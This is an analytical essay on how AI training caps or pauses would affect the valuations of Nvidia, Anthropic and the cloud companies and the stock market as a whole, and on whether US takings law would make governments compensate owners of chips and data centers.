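yearly purchases = installed stock × (1 ÷ chip life + growth rate)

If chips lasted five years and the stock of them grew by 20% a year, purchases would be $292 billion a year, nearly two thirds of the latest rate. The stock would have to grow by 43% in the first year to keep Nvidia's sales where they are. If the coalition in MIRI's draft treaty limited chip production, sales would be near the bottom of this range. A training cap that left chip production alone might put sales much closer to the top, if demand for existing models kept rising.

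The $730 billion figure for the stock rests partly on an estimate that the world bought $390 billion of chips in 2026, and Nvidia's recent results support that estimate. The company reported revenue of $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion in the two quarters before the latest one. It expects about $130 billion in the quarter after the latest one, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Adjusted to the calendar year, those figures imply world purchases of about $400 billion.

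### What Anthropic could earn without new models

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026).

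Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. But it made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This was mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, at higher prices than under its long contracts, and took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Because earnings were negative, the formula attributes more than 100% of Anthropic's value to growth, which is not very informative.

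A better starting point is what Anthropic would earn if it stopped developing new models and kept its customers. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its costs were about $17 billion. About $8 billion of that went to things other than computing, and serving paying customers took at most another $3.4 billion. With only those two costs, it would have made an operating profit of about $4.8 billion, or 30% of revenue.

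At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, and a 30% margin would give it a pre-tax profit of about $20 billion. If that profit never grew, it would be worth roughly $200 billion at a 10% required return. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that the company also had $132 billion of cash. The profit and cash would together be worth about $335 billion, so about $1.2 trillion of the listing price, or 78%, would depend on growth.

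Some of that growth could happen under a training cap. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Huxiu, and many companies have barely started to use today's models. If revenue doubled before levelling off, the business and the cash would be worth about $540 billion, and the amount at risk would fall to just under $1 trillion, or 64%. However, about 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage and can quickly cut their spending if a cheaper model does the same job.

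These estimates also hold only if Anthropic could get out of paying for computing it no longer needed, or resell it. Rijo reports that its purchase commitments and leases come to $895 billion over about two decades. That is $45 billion a year if spread evenly, while serving customers at the third quarter's pace would cost about $14 billion a year. The $31 billion difference is larger than the $20 billion profit. If Anthropic could find neither customers nor subtenants for the surplus, its existing business would be worth less than nothing to its shareholders, and the cloud companies and landlords would start to bear the loss.

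### What the listing price requires

Another way to read the price is to ask how large Anthropic must become for its new shareholders to earn the return they want. If it pays no dividends, the required revenue after n years is

revenue = price × (1 + required return)ⁿ ÷ (price-to-earnings ratio × profit margin)

Suppose that in late 2031 investors pay 25 times yearly earnings for the company, which is fairly generous for a large business whose growth has slowed. The table starts from the $1.5 trillion listing value, and its growth rates start from the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year.

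| Net profit margin in 2031 | Revenue needed for a 10% yearly return | Revenue needed for a 15% yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $483 billion (48% growth a year) | $603 billion (55% a year) |
| 30% | $322 billion (37% a year) | $402 billion (43% a year) |
| 40% | $242 billion (29% a year) | $302 billion (35% a year) |

These numbers are large but not absurd for this company. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats that as disappointing. Growth of 47% a year for five more years would be enough for most of the cases in the table. Anthropic probably could not grow that much if a limit kept its models roughly as good as they are now, because its rise from $41 million of revenue in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 came with a series of much better models.

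Margins matter about as much as growth. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the listing, estimates that the company's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if its gross margin dropped below 35%. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter. If converting training chips to inference lowered the price of inference by 18%, the low end of the earlier estimate, and Anthropic's costs stayed the same, a 44% margin would fall to 32%. Renting chips at the new, lower prices would cut its costs too, but its long contracts would delay that.

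### Legal limits in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic told buyers of its shares that regulation could slow it down, including some that it is asking for itself. In a passage quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, the company says it supports industry-wide standards, mainly on the use of AI to speed up AI development, and warns that such measures could limit its products and "affect how and when we develop or release new models". Lansing also cites a report that Anthropic has proposed a law letting the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

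Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He adds that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A limit on such research would therefore reduce the growth that the listing price depends on most. Anthropic's own rules may apply before any law does. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in a November amendment that its models might "imminently" reach a threshold that its safety policy sets for AI that dramatically accelerates progress.

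Anthropic's shareholders would have little power to stop it from accepting a limit. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. A company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing.

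Buyers had all these warnings before they paid $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The price alone doesn't show whether it already includes a discount for a future limit or whether most buyers thought a strict limit too unlikely to factor in.

### OpenAI and private valuations

A valuation from a funding round is less reliable than one from a public listing. OpenAI's valuation in a round is the price the newest investors pay per share, multiplied by the total number of shares. Those investors often receive special rights, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold, so the price they pay can overstate what ordinary shares are worth. Valuations from funding rounds also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's was $183 billion when Fortune (2026) profiled the company in December 2025, and eight times as high at the listing eleven months later.

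If investors require a 10% annual return, and OpenAI earns a 30% margin and is priced at 25 times earnings, every $100 billion of valuation in a funding round requires about $21 billion of revenue five years later. A round at $1 trillion would require about $215 billion. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so most of its value must rest on future profits. PitchBook expected Anthropic's gross margin to become the benchmark for OpenAI's listing. If so, bad news about the economics of one lab's models would lower the value of both labs, and so would a limit that applied to both.

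### Why Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon need separate treatment

Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon would probably lose a smaller share of their value than Nvidia or Anthropic, because their advertising, office software, shopping and ordinary cloud businesses would continue. The difference is hard to estimate. These companies added AI to products they already sold, so a customer who pays more for an office subscription may be paying for AI, for email or for both. Some AI spending also protects existing revenue. If Alphabet improves its search engine to keep users from moving to chatbots, its accounts do not show how much revenue that saved.

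Spending is no easier to divide, because the same budgets pay for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Wachter and Wachter add that the companies define capital spending differently. Microsoft's figure includes some leases that Amazon's and Alphabet's leave out.

The cloud companies' expected growth also depends partly on the labs' plans. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, according to Rijo, and about $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, according to Huxiu. These sums are revenue, and only the profit on them belongs to the cloud companies' shareholders, so only the lost profit should be added to the loss in Anthropic's value. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so adding the fall in these investors' value to the fall in the labs' value would count part of the loss twice.

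Wachter and Wachter roughly rank companies by how much each has bet on AI. They compare each company's investment from 2024 to 2027 with its investment in 2022 and calculate how much more productive its AI equipment must have become to justify the increase. The multiple is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Amazon's figure is probably too low, since its large 2022 budget included many warehouses. Oracle's position is clearer, since it has raised its investment far more relative to 2022 than any of the others and has fewer other businesses to fall back on.

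### What the investment boom implies about expectations

Share prices are one source of evidence about what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an investment professional, look instead at company spending. They argue that a company would not buy this much equipment unless its managers thought it would be profitable, so the amount of investment shows how productive managers believe AI has become.

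In their model, companies add equipment until the last dollar earns only its required return plus depreciation. The profitable amount of equipment then rises in proportion to productivity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wore out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned $620 billion worth. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested about $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. Axios also reports that these five companies are likely to spend more than $1 trillion that year. The model assumes that they reach the new level at once and then replace a quarter of it in each of the three remaining years, which gives

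productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

Managers are behaving as though AI had become 2.7 times as productive. If that gain has actually happened, a training cap would not cancel it, because the models that produced it could keep running.

The cap would remove the chance of further gains. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The prospect of the 2029 jump raises the amount of equipment the companies want to own that year from $1.7 trillion to $3 trillion. If neither jump comes, they end up with $1.8 trillion of equipment and spend $441 billion a year to replace it, about 60% less than they are likely to spend in 2027. One jump raises the final stock to $4.7 trillion, and two raise it to $12.8 trillion. The probability-weighted average is $6 trillion, of which 71% depends on breakthroughs that have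 not happened.

That 71% is close to the estimates for Anthropic, but it deserves less weight than the 2.7 multiple. The multiple comes from investment data, while the 50% is an assumption, chosen because it represents the greatest uncertainty. With a 20% chance each year, the share that depends on future breakthroughs falls to 44%. A jump in productivity could also come from better chips or from companies learning to use the models they have, and most training caps would allow both.

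Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers may also be wrong. If AI investment is a bubble, the value it would have lost anyway does not count as stranded.

### Could a cap make some companies worth more?

All these calculations treat a limit as bad for shareholders, but a company spending heavily to keep up with its rivals might welcome a rule that made everyone stop. Wachter and Wachter cite work by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) on research races in which the winner takes most of the market. Each company invests as though it might win, and together they invest more than they would if they could agree on a total. No company can safely stop alone, but a training cap would stop them all at once. It might also protect the leaders, since a new company could not train a model to compete with theirs.

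If the five largest cloud companies cut their yearly investment from $1,090 billion to $441 billion, they would have about $650 billion more in cash each year. Their shareholders would gain only if the cancelled investment would have been worth less than it cost. For example, a company that cancelled $100 billion of data centers it had planned because of the race would be $10 billion better off if they would have been worth $90 billion, but $20 billion worse off if they would have been worth $120 billion.

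For a lab valued like Anthropic, the savings from a cap would fall far short of offsetting the lost growth. Even if a cap eliminated all of Anthropic's costs, including the cost of serving customers, and left its revenue at $68 billion a year, the company would be worth $680 billion at a 10% required return. That is less than half its listing value of $1.5 trillion. To support that value without growth, it would need a profit of $150 billion a year, more than twice its present revenue. A cap could raise the value of such a company only if it also led to several times as many sales or much higher prices.

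Labs could charge higher prices only if the cap protected them from competition, which depends on where the government sets it. MIRI's draft would let companies keep running existing models that took far more computing to train than it would allow for new ones, so nobody could build a rival from scratch. But several leading labs and makers of free models already have such models, and they would still compete on price. If the cap were set just above the size of today's largest models, followers could catch up while the leaders could barely scale up, which would be worse for the leaders than no cap.

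The labs' policy requests suggest that they see more to gain from mild rules than from strict ones. Lansing notes that Anthropic opposed a California safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed a weaker one. Anthropic's support for an industry-wide slowdown could still be sincere, and could also make commercial sense if it fears falling behind. Neither motive implies that its shares would rise under a strict cap.

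Part of whatever the cloud companies saved would come out of Nvidia shareholders' profits. At the latest margins, about 56 cents of every dollar that customers spend with Nvidia is profit for its shareholders. An investor who holds both Nvidia and its customers, as most index funds do, would gain from a cancelled purchase only if the equipment would have been worth less than about 44 cents for every dollar spent on it. A race can lead companies to buy equipment that is worth less than they spend but more than that threshold, so a cap could raise the value of some cloud companies and still leave investors as a group worse off.

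## Estimates of how far markets would fall

Share prices would fall as soon as governments announced a limit, or earlier if investors saw one coming. The most detailed estimate comes from a model that a private investor published in May 2026, partly because he was worried about his own AI shares. He estimates that a two-year pause would cut the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion.

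### A model of a two-year pause

The investor assumes that accidents and job losses alarm governments in late 2027, and that an international agency enforces limits in 2028 and 2029 on data centers above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI of 2026. The limits slow progress in AI capabilities to a fifth of its former pace and cut spending on training by 90%, though cheaper computing increases demand for inference somewhat. After those two years, development continues under regulation at half the speed it would otherwise have had.

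| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | $4.5 trillion (56%) | $4.0 trillion (50%) |
| Five largest cloud companies | $22 trillion | $7.5 trillion (34%) | $5.2 trillion (24%) |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | $2.1 trillion (69%) | $1.9 trillion (64%) |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | $1.7 trillion (44%) | $1.4 trillion (34%) |
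| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | $4.2 trillion (12%) | $0.2 trillion (1%) |
| Total | $72 trillion | $20.0 trillion (28%) | $12.7 trillion (18%) |

The loss for the labs is close to the 64% to 78% of Anthropic's listing price that appeared to depend on growth. The loss for chipmakers is well below the 85% calculated for Nvidia on the assumption that customers would buy only replacement chips.

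The investor expects companies outside AI to recover almost completely within a year. He thinks markets will overreact at first because frightened shareholders sell and lenders issue margin calls, which require people who bought shares with borrowed money to put up more cash or sell. He also expects a pause to keep interest rates to about 7% in 2029, compared with 11% if AI companies kept borrowing enormous sums. A steady profit of $1 billion a year is worth $9.1 billion at 11% and $14.3 billion at 7%, so lower rates would help companies that don't depend on AI.

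In the model, shareholders lose mostly because AI revenue grows more slowly after the pause. Without a pause, AI revenue grows from $1.5 trillion in 2028 to $201 trillion in 2040, compared with only $26 trillion in 2040 with one. Before discounting, the two pause years account for less than 1% of the total difference, and the years from 2038 to 2040 account for 70%. The length of the pause therefore hardly changes the result. A one-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%.

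The estimate depends more on the assumptions about how central AI is to the economy and how much of its value requires new frontier training runs. The index falls by 18.9% if both are low and by 35.9% if both are high. Both figures assume that, without a pause, GDP growth would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040. The investor presents this as what markets would believe in 2028, when he thinks investors will have been surprised by how powerful AI is. Investors who never came to believe it would have much less to lose.

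The model's estimate that the AI sector's market value would fall by $840 trillion can't be right. That is 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, and shareholders cannot lose more than the revenue their companies would have collected. The losses for the four AI groups in the table add up to $15.8 trillion, or about 14% of the lost revenue, which is far more plausible.

The model also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports that the consultancy Capital Economics expects the S&P 500 to be 17% below its October 2026 peak by the end of 2027 as AI investment slows. That forecast involves no limit on AI. If an index at 100 would have fallen to 83 without a pause, and a pause took it to 72, the pause would be responsible for 11 of the 28 points lost.

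One reader of the model argued that the labs can earn the returns investors expect only by replacing human workers on a huge scale, which voters might not tolerate. If so, AI companies would be worth less than the model assumes even without a pause. Another reader objected that the investor conflates the market with the economy, since investors who sell AI shares will look for the next most promising companies.

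Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, study what would happen to consumer spending if sentiment about AI turned negative and the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%. The two Atlanta Fed economists chose these declines as scenarios and don't predict any of them. The investor's estimate for a pause is close to the smallest of the three.

### Would destroying the supply chain cost twice as much?

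The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In July 2026, a reader of the plan's announcement proposed that the United States, its allies and China go much further by destroying many existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. He thought it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading AI systems again, and hoped the pause could last a century. He accepted that the stock market would crash, but doubted that investors would lose more than twice as much as under Plan A, which would also halt the growth they were counting on.

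A critic replied that delaying enormous growth by 100 years should destroy far more than twice as much value as delaying it by ten. The proposer could be right only if a ten-year delay destroyed most of the value. The critic thought low real interest rates (rates after inflation) ruled that out. People who lend at those rates value a payment in ten years at more than half as much as the same payment today.

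Simple discounting shows when each of them is right. If a delay of T years postpones a gain without changing its size, the share of its present value that investors lose is

loss = 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵀ

| Discount rate | Loss from a 10-year delay | Loss from a 20-year delay | Loss from a 100-year delay | 100-year loss ÷ 10-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 86% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 39% | 62% | 99% | 2.6 |
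| 7% | 49% | 74% | Almost 100% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 61% | 85% | Almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 15% | 75% | 94% | Almost 100% | 1.3 |

The critic is right at discount rates below about 7%, which include the real interest rates he had in mind. But those are rates for safe loans. Shareholders in AI companies take large risks and want returns of perhaps 10% to 15%, and at those rates a century's delay costs less than twice as much as a decade's. If the industry came back after only 20 years, the proposer would be right at every discount rate, because the second decade of a delay always costs less than the first.

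The critic could have made a better argument, which is that Plan A allows a lot of growth during the ten years. Suppose that under Plan A 30% of the expected gain arrived on schedule and the rest arrived ten years late, while dismantling the supply chain delayed all of it by a century. At a 10% discount rate, Plan A would cost investors 43% of the gain's present value. Dismantling would cost them nearly all of it, or 2.3 times as much. Dismantling would also destroy equipment that Plan A keeps in use. A shutdown alone would strand $0.9 trillion to $1.1 trillion of data centers, not counting the chip factories, some of which also make processors for phones and laptops.

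The proposer conceded the point about delay but argued that Plan A begins with a temporary full shutdown, which investors couldn't be sure governments would ever lift. He now guessed that the initial crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling the supply chain. The critic answered that investors would also see a good chance of the shutdown ending very soon. The critic agreed that a 30% probability of destroying all the chips should cause a crash at least 30% as large as the full one, but thought the probability was about half that.

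Their disagreement makes less difference than it seems to. At a 2% discount rate, a ten-year delay costs 21% as much as a 100-year delay. If investors see a 30% chance that Plan A turns into dismantling, the initial crash is 30% + 70% × 21%, or about 45% of the full crash. If they see a 15% chance, it is about 33%, and both figures are within the proposer's range. At a 10% discount rate, both would be around 70%, unless growth during the ten years made up for part of the loss.

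### What the price already includes

An announcement moves prices only as far as it surprises investors. Suppose a share is worth N if there is never a limit and L if there is one, and investors put the probability of a limit at p. Ignoring any extra discount for risk, the share trades at (1 − p) × N + p × L. When governments announce the limit, the price drops to L, so

fall on announcement = (1 − p) × (N − L)

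Take a share worth $100 without a limit and $40 with a permanent one.

| Probability investors already assign | Price before the announcement | Fall on announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $60 (60%) |
| 10% | $94 | $54 (57%) |
| 50% | $70 | $30 (43%) |
| 90% | $46 | $6 (13%) |

The limit costs shareholders $60 in every row. If Congress debated a bill for a year and its passage became almost certain, most of that $60 would disappear during the debate, and the final vote would barely move the price. News that only changes the odds moves the price by the change in probability multiplied by the $60 gap, so a rise from 10% to 20% would take $6 off this share.

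A temporary limit costs shareholders much less if they believe it will end. Suppose the $100 share earns $10 a year without a limit and $4 a year under one, and shareholders require a 10% return. A pause that is certain to end after two years reduces earnings by $6 a year, a loss with a present value of about $10, so the share falls to $90. If investors see an even chance that the pause becomes permanent, the expected loss is midway between $10 and $60, and the share falls to $65. Doubt about the end date therefore more than triples the fall, even if the pause does end on time. Writing the date into law would help only if investors believed that governments would let the limit lapse. They have no such assurance in the investor's model, where development resumes at half speed.

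Expected compensation also affects the price. If shareholders were sure that a government would repay the whole $60, the share price would hardly move on the announcement. A fall in price therefore measures the loss that investors expect to bear after compensation.

### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

Past price movements give some evidence of how large these gaps are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time and had reportedly cost far less to train. Investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the loss at about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

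*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), compares the reaction to DeepSeek R1 with the reaction to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 at prices closer to those of its leading rivals. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% in both cases, but individual companies fared differently. Nvidia lost only 4.6% after Kimi K3, while the Chinese lab Zhipu AI lost 35%. After DeepSeek's release, Meta's shares rose 1.9% and Amazon's 0.2%, as one might expect of chip buyers that might now need fewer chips.

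The DeepSeek episode shows that a change in expected demand can remove a sixth of Nvidia's value in a day, but it is a poor guide to how much a training cap would remove. DeepSeek appeared to make AI cheaper, which would encourage more use, whereas a cap would stop models from improving. Taboga warns that company earnings reports were also moving prices then, and treats neither set of returns as an estimate of what the release caused. Investors may also have been wrong. Demand for AI chips did not decline in the next 18 months, and by mid-September 2026 Nvidia was worth nearly 50% more than before the fall.

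### When AI leaders called for a slowdown

A closer parallel came on Saturday, September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly supported him. Nvidia closed 3.4% lower on Monday, losing $177 billion of market value, according to 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*. Shares in companies further up the supply chain fell more. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, lost 7.3%, and the French supplier Soitec lost 12.6%.

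Some of the biggest chip buyers gained that morning. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. The analyst Gil Luria told her that slower progress would let the cloud companies save on new data centers, the same gain that ending a race would bring. Amazon, another large buyer, fell 1.6%.

Under the probability formula, the 3.4% fall in Nvidia's shares corresponds to a rise of roughly four to six percentage points in the probability of a strict limit, if such a limit would remove between 56% and 85% of the company's value. That assumes nothing else moved the price, which is doubtful. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Luria himself doubted that the labs were really slowing down, because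 none had announced a halt to training.

The bill to ban superintelligence followed on September 23. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even if the bill raised the probability of a strict limit by half a percentage point, Nvidia's market value should have fallen by no more than about $22 billion. The company had gained $442 billion in one day in August after a strong sales forecast, so nobody could pick out a $22 billion fall. An unchanged share price on the day of such a bill would be evidence only that investors did not expect it to pass, not that it would be harmless to them. The effect of talks between the United States and China is even harder to measure, because news of them tends to emerge over days or weeks, so there is no single moment before and after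 which to compare prices.

### The midterm elections and data center construction

The largest price reaction so far followed the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and many governorships, and voters in several places approved measures to slow data center construction. On the first day of trading, the market moved roughly as one would expect under a build freeze, with losses concentrated among suppliers. The power company Vistra fell 14% and the equipment maker Vertiv 13%, while the S&P 500 and some of the largest technology companies rose (Gioino 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*).

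A day later almost everything fell, although no new federal law had taken effect. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 9%, its rival AMD lost 17%, and the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion. The index's loss is almost twice the remaining value of all the world's AI data centers, and at least 16 times the value that a permanent worldwide build freeze would strand in unfinished buildings.

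Investors were partly revising their forecasts of growth. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses put about 30% of the American data center capacity due in 2028 at risk. If the United States keeps taking 72% of the world's AI computing, the capacity at risk is about 22% of the world's new capacity for that year. But at Nvidia's latest rate of profit, losing 22% of its sales for one year would cost it about $57 billion, or roughly 1% of a $5 trillion company. A 9% fall would be justified only if investors feared several years of lost sales, or something worse than construction pauses.

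Fear and debt probably explain some of the rest. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) quotes a fund manager who called the selloff "a true panic". Four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors, including makers of everyday consumer goods, were still up when Gioino wrote that afternoon, but all 11 closed lower. Shares in CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, fell 10% because it relies heavily on borrowing to expand, even though a shortage of data centers might have helped it. The yearly cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record 12.7% of the amount insured. Weak earnings at other technology companies and a rebound in oil prices also weighed on the market.

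### Why a price fall makes a poor bill

A government that used share prices to calculate compensation would compensate shareholders for the whole fall, including the part caused by panic. In the investor's model, the loss to shareholders is $20.0 trillion at first but shrinks to $12.7 trillion after a year, so a payment based on the first day would be 58% too high. Waiting a year would remove some of the panic from the price, but the price would then also reflect a year of unrelated news about interest rates, wars and rival products.

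The government would also overcompensate investors as a group for value that had moved from one company to another. Suppose a cap lowers Nvidia's value by $200 billion and raises the cloud companies' value by $80 billion because they no longer have to buy as many chips. Investors as a group have lost $120 billion. If the government pays Nvidia's shareholders $200 billion and collects nothing from the cloud companies' shareholders, an index fund that owns all of these companies ends up with more than it had before the cap.

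Shares also change hands too quickly for a later payment to reach the people who took the loss. Someone who sold Nvidia shares on the evening of January 27, 2025 missed the whole recovery, and the buyer made a large profit. If a government had later paid $589 billion to whoever then held Nvidia shares, the buyer would also have received the seller's compensation.

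## Which losses the law makes governments pay for

Courts decide whether to compensate an owner by looking at what property the owner had and what the government did to it. A fall in share prices alone does not qualify. The rules differ between the United States, where most AI equipment is, and Europe and China, but in all three an owner has a far better claim for chips the government seizes than for profits on models nobody has trained yet. The main exception is investment treaties, which protect some foreign owners more generously.

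### Taking chips and restricting their use

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Physical seizure is the simplest case. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a program that supported raisin prices by making growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one season and 30% in the next. The government argued that this was not a taking because growers would receive any profit left after it sold the raisins and covered its costs. The Court ruled that the government had to pay market value, and that the duty to compensate covers movable property as well as land.

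A government that moved privately owned chips into its own data centers would therefore almost certainly have to pay for them. MIRI's draft treaty mentions eminent domain for this purpose. Monitoring could cost it much less. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made landlords accept cable equipment that filled at most 1.5 cubic feet. If inspectors permanently bolted monitors into a data center, the government might owe the owner something for the space, but probably nothing for the training runs that the monitors prevented.

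The law treats a rule that leaves property with its owner very differently, even if the rule costs the owner just as much. The raisin growers accepted that the government could ban the sale of raisins without automatically owing them anything. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had already reached a similar result for traders in Native American artifacts that contained eagle feathers. The government had banned the sale of the artifacts even though the feathers predated the laws protecting the birds. The Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. It also cited Prohibition, when brewers got no compensation for stocks of drink they could no longer sell.

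The traders had complained about lost profits. The Court called these "a slender reed" for a claim when the government had not physically restricted the property, because predicting profits is largely speculation and judges are not especially good at it. This reasoning would weigh heavily against compensation for expectation value. Roughly $1.2 trillion of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing price depends on growth, and a training cap would take no existing property that corresponds to that value. If a law banned the sale of Nvidia's unsold chips, they would be in much the same position as the brewers' stocks.

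Contracts get little more protection. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had agreed to buy steel at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output for the war. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the buyer's contract without taking it, and so owed the buyer nothing. A cloud company whose largest customer stopped training models because of a cap would have an even weaker claim, since the government would not have requisitioned anything.

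### Why destroying chips is different

An order to destroy chips is harder to classify, because the owner loses them completely but the government does not get them. The closest recent dispute is about bump stocks, attachments that make a semi-automatic rifle fire much like a machine gun. After a mass shooting in 2017, the federal firearms agency classified them as machine guns. It gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, according to *CFC allegation that govt ordered destruction of bump stocks pleaded physical takings* (2025), a post on a property law blog.

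The first bump stock owners to sue lost. Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021) explains that the appeal court thought federal law on machine guns had limited the owners' rights from the start. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks were not machine guns. Midpage's *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025) describes how an earlier case, which had also failed, returned to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the US government. The owners of 85,000 destroyed bump stocks argued that they had suffered a physical taking. *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026) reports that the court rejected the government's argument that an order to destroy or surrender property does not appropriate it. The ruling lets the claim proceed but does not award any money.

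Chip owners would have a stronger case than the bump stock owners did, because no law restricted the ownership of AI chips in American data centers when they bought them. But they could still lose. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down privately owned cedar trees, without paying for their value, to stop a disease from spreading to apple orchards. A government that believed a stock of chips threatened the public would rely on that case.

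Ordering owners to switch their chips off would probably cost the government much less in compensation than taking the chips. The judges in *Andrus* considered it crucial that the traders kept the right to possess their artifacts. An owner with $20 billion of idle accelerators would also still possess them, and could wait for the law to change. If the ban is permanent, though, the owner is hardly better off than if the chips had been destroyed. Legislators would have to weigh the lower compensation against the fact that this kind of shutdown is the easiest to reverse.

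### When a restriction goes too far

American courts sometimes order a government to pay for restricting the use of property, and lawyers call such a restriction a regulatory taking. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) comes closest to a fixed rule. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state banned building on them. A trial court found the lots worthless and awarded him $1.2 million. The Supreme Court held that a state must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already ruled out that use.

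The rule for total losses would help few owners of data centers, because most of the sites would keep some value for ordinary computing. Even in Lucas's case, Justice Kennedy doubted that a beachfront lot could be worthless. The Court also treated movable property differently from land. It reasoned that because governments have always controlled commerce closely, owners should expect that a new rule might make their goods worthless, at least when the only way to profit from the goods is to make and sell them. That condition fits Nvidia's inventory but not chips that a cloud company runs for its customers. The cloud company could argue that its chips are productive equipment and deserve more protection, though the Court has never said how much.

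Courts judge nearly every other restriction by the balancing test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal put a 50-story office building on top of it, and the Court found no taking. Judges weigh the economic impact on the owner, how much the rule upset the expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. Governments usually do well under this test, according to *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*.

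A regulation can take away most of a property's value without the government owing compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles had banned brickmaking in a neighborhood where one owner's land was worth about $800,000 as a brickyard and $60,000 for anything else. The Supreme Court upheld the ban without compensation, although the owner stood to lose 92.5% of the land's value. In *Walcek v. United States* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims noted that it had generally looked for losses well above 85% before requiring compensation.

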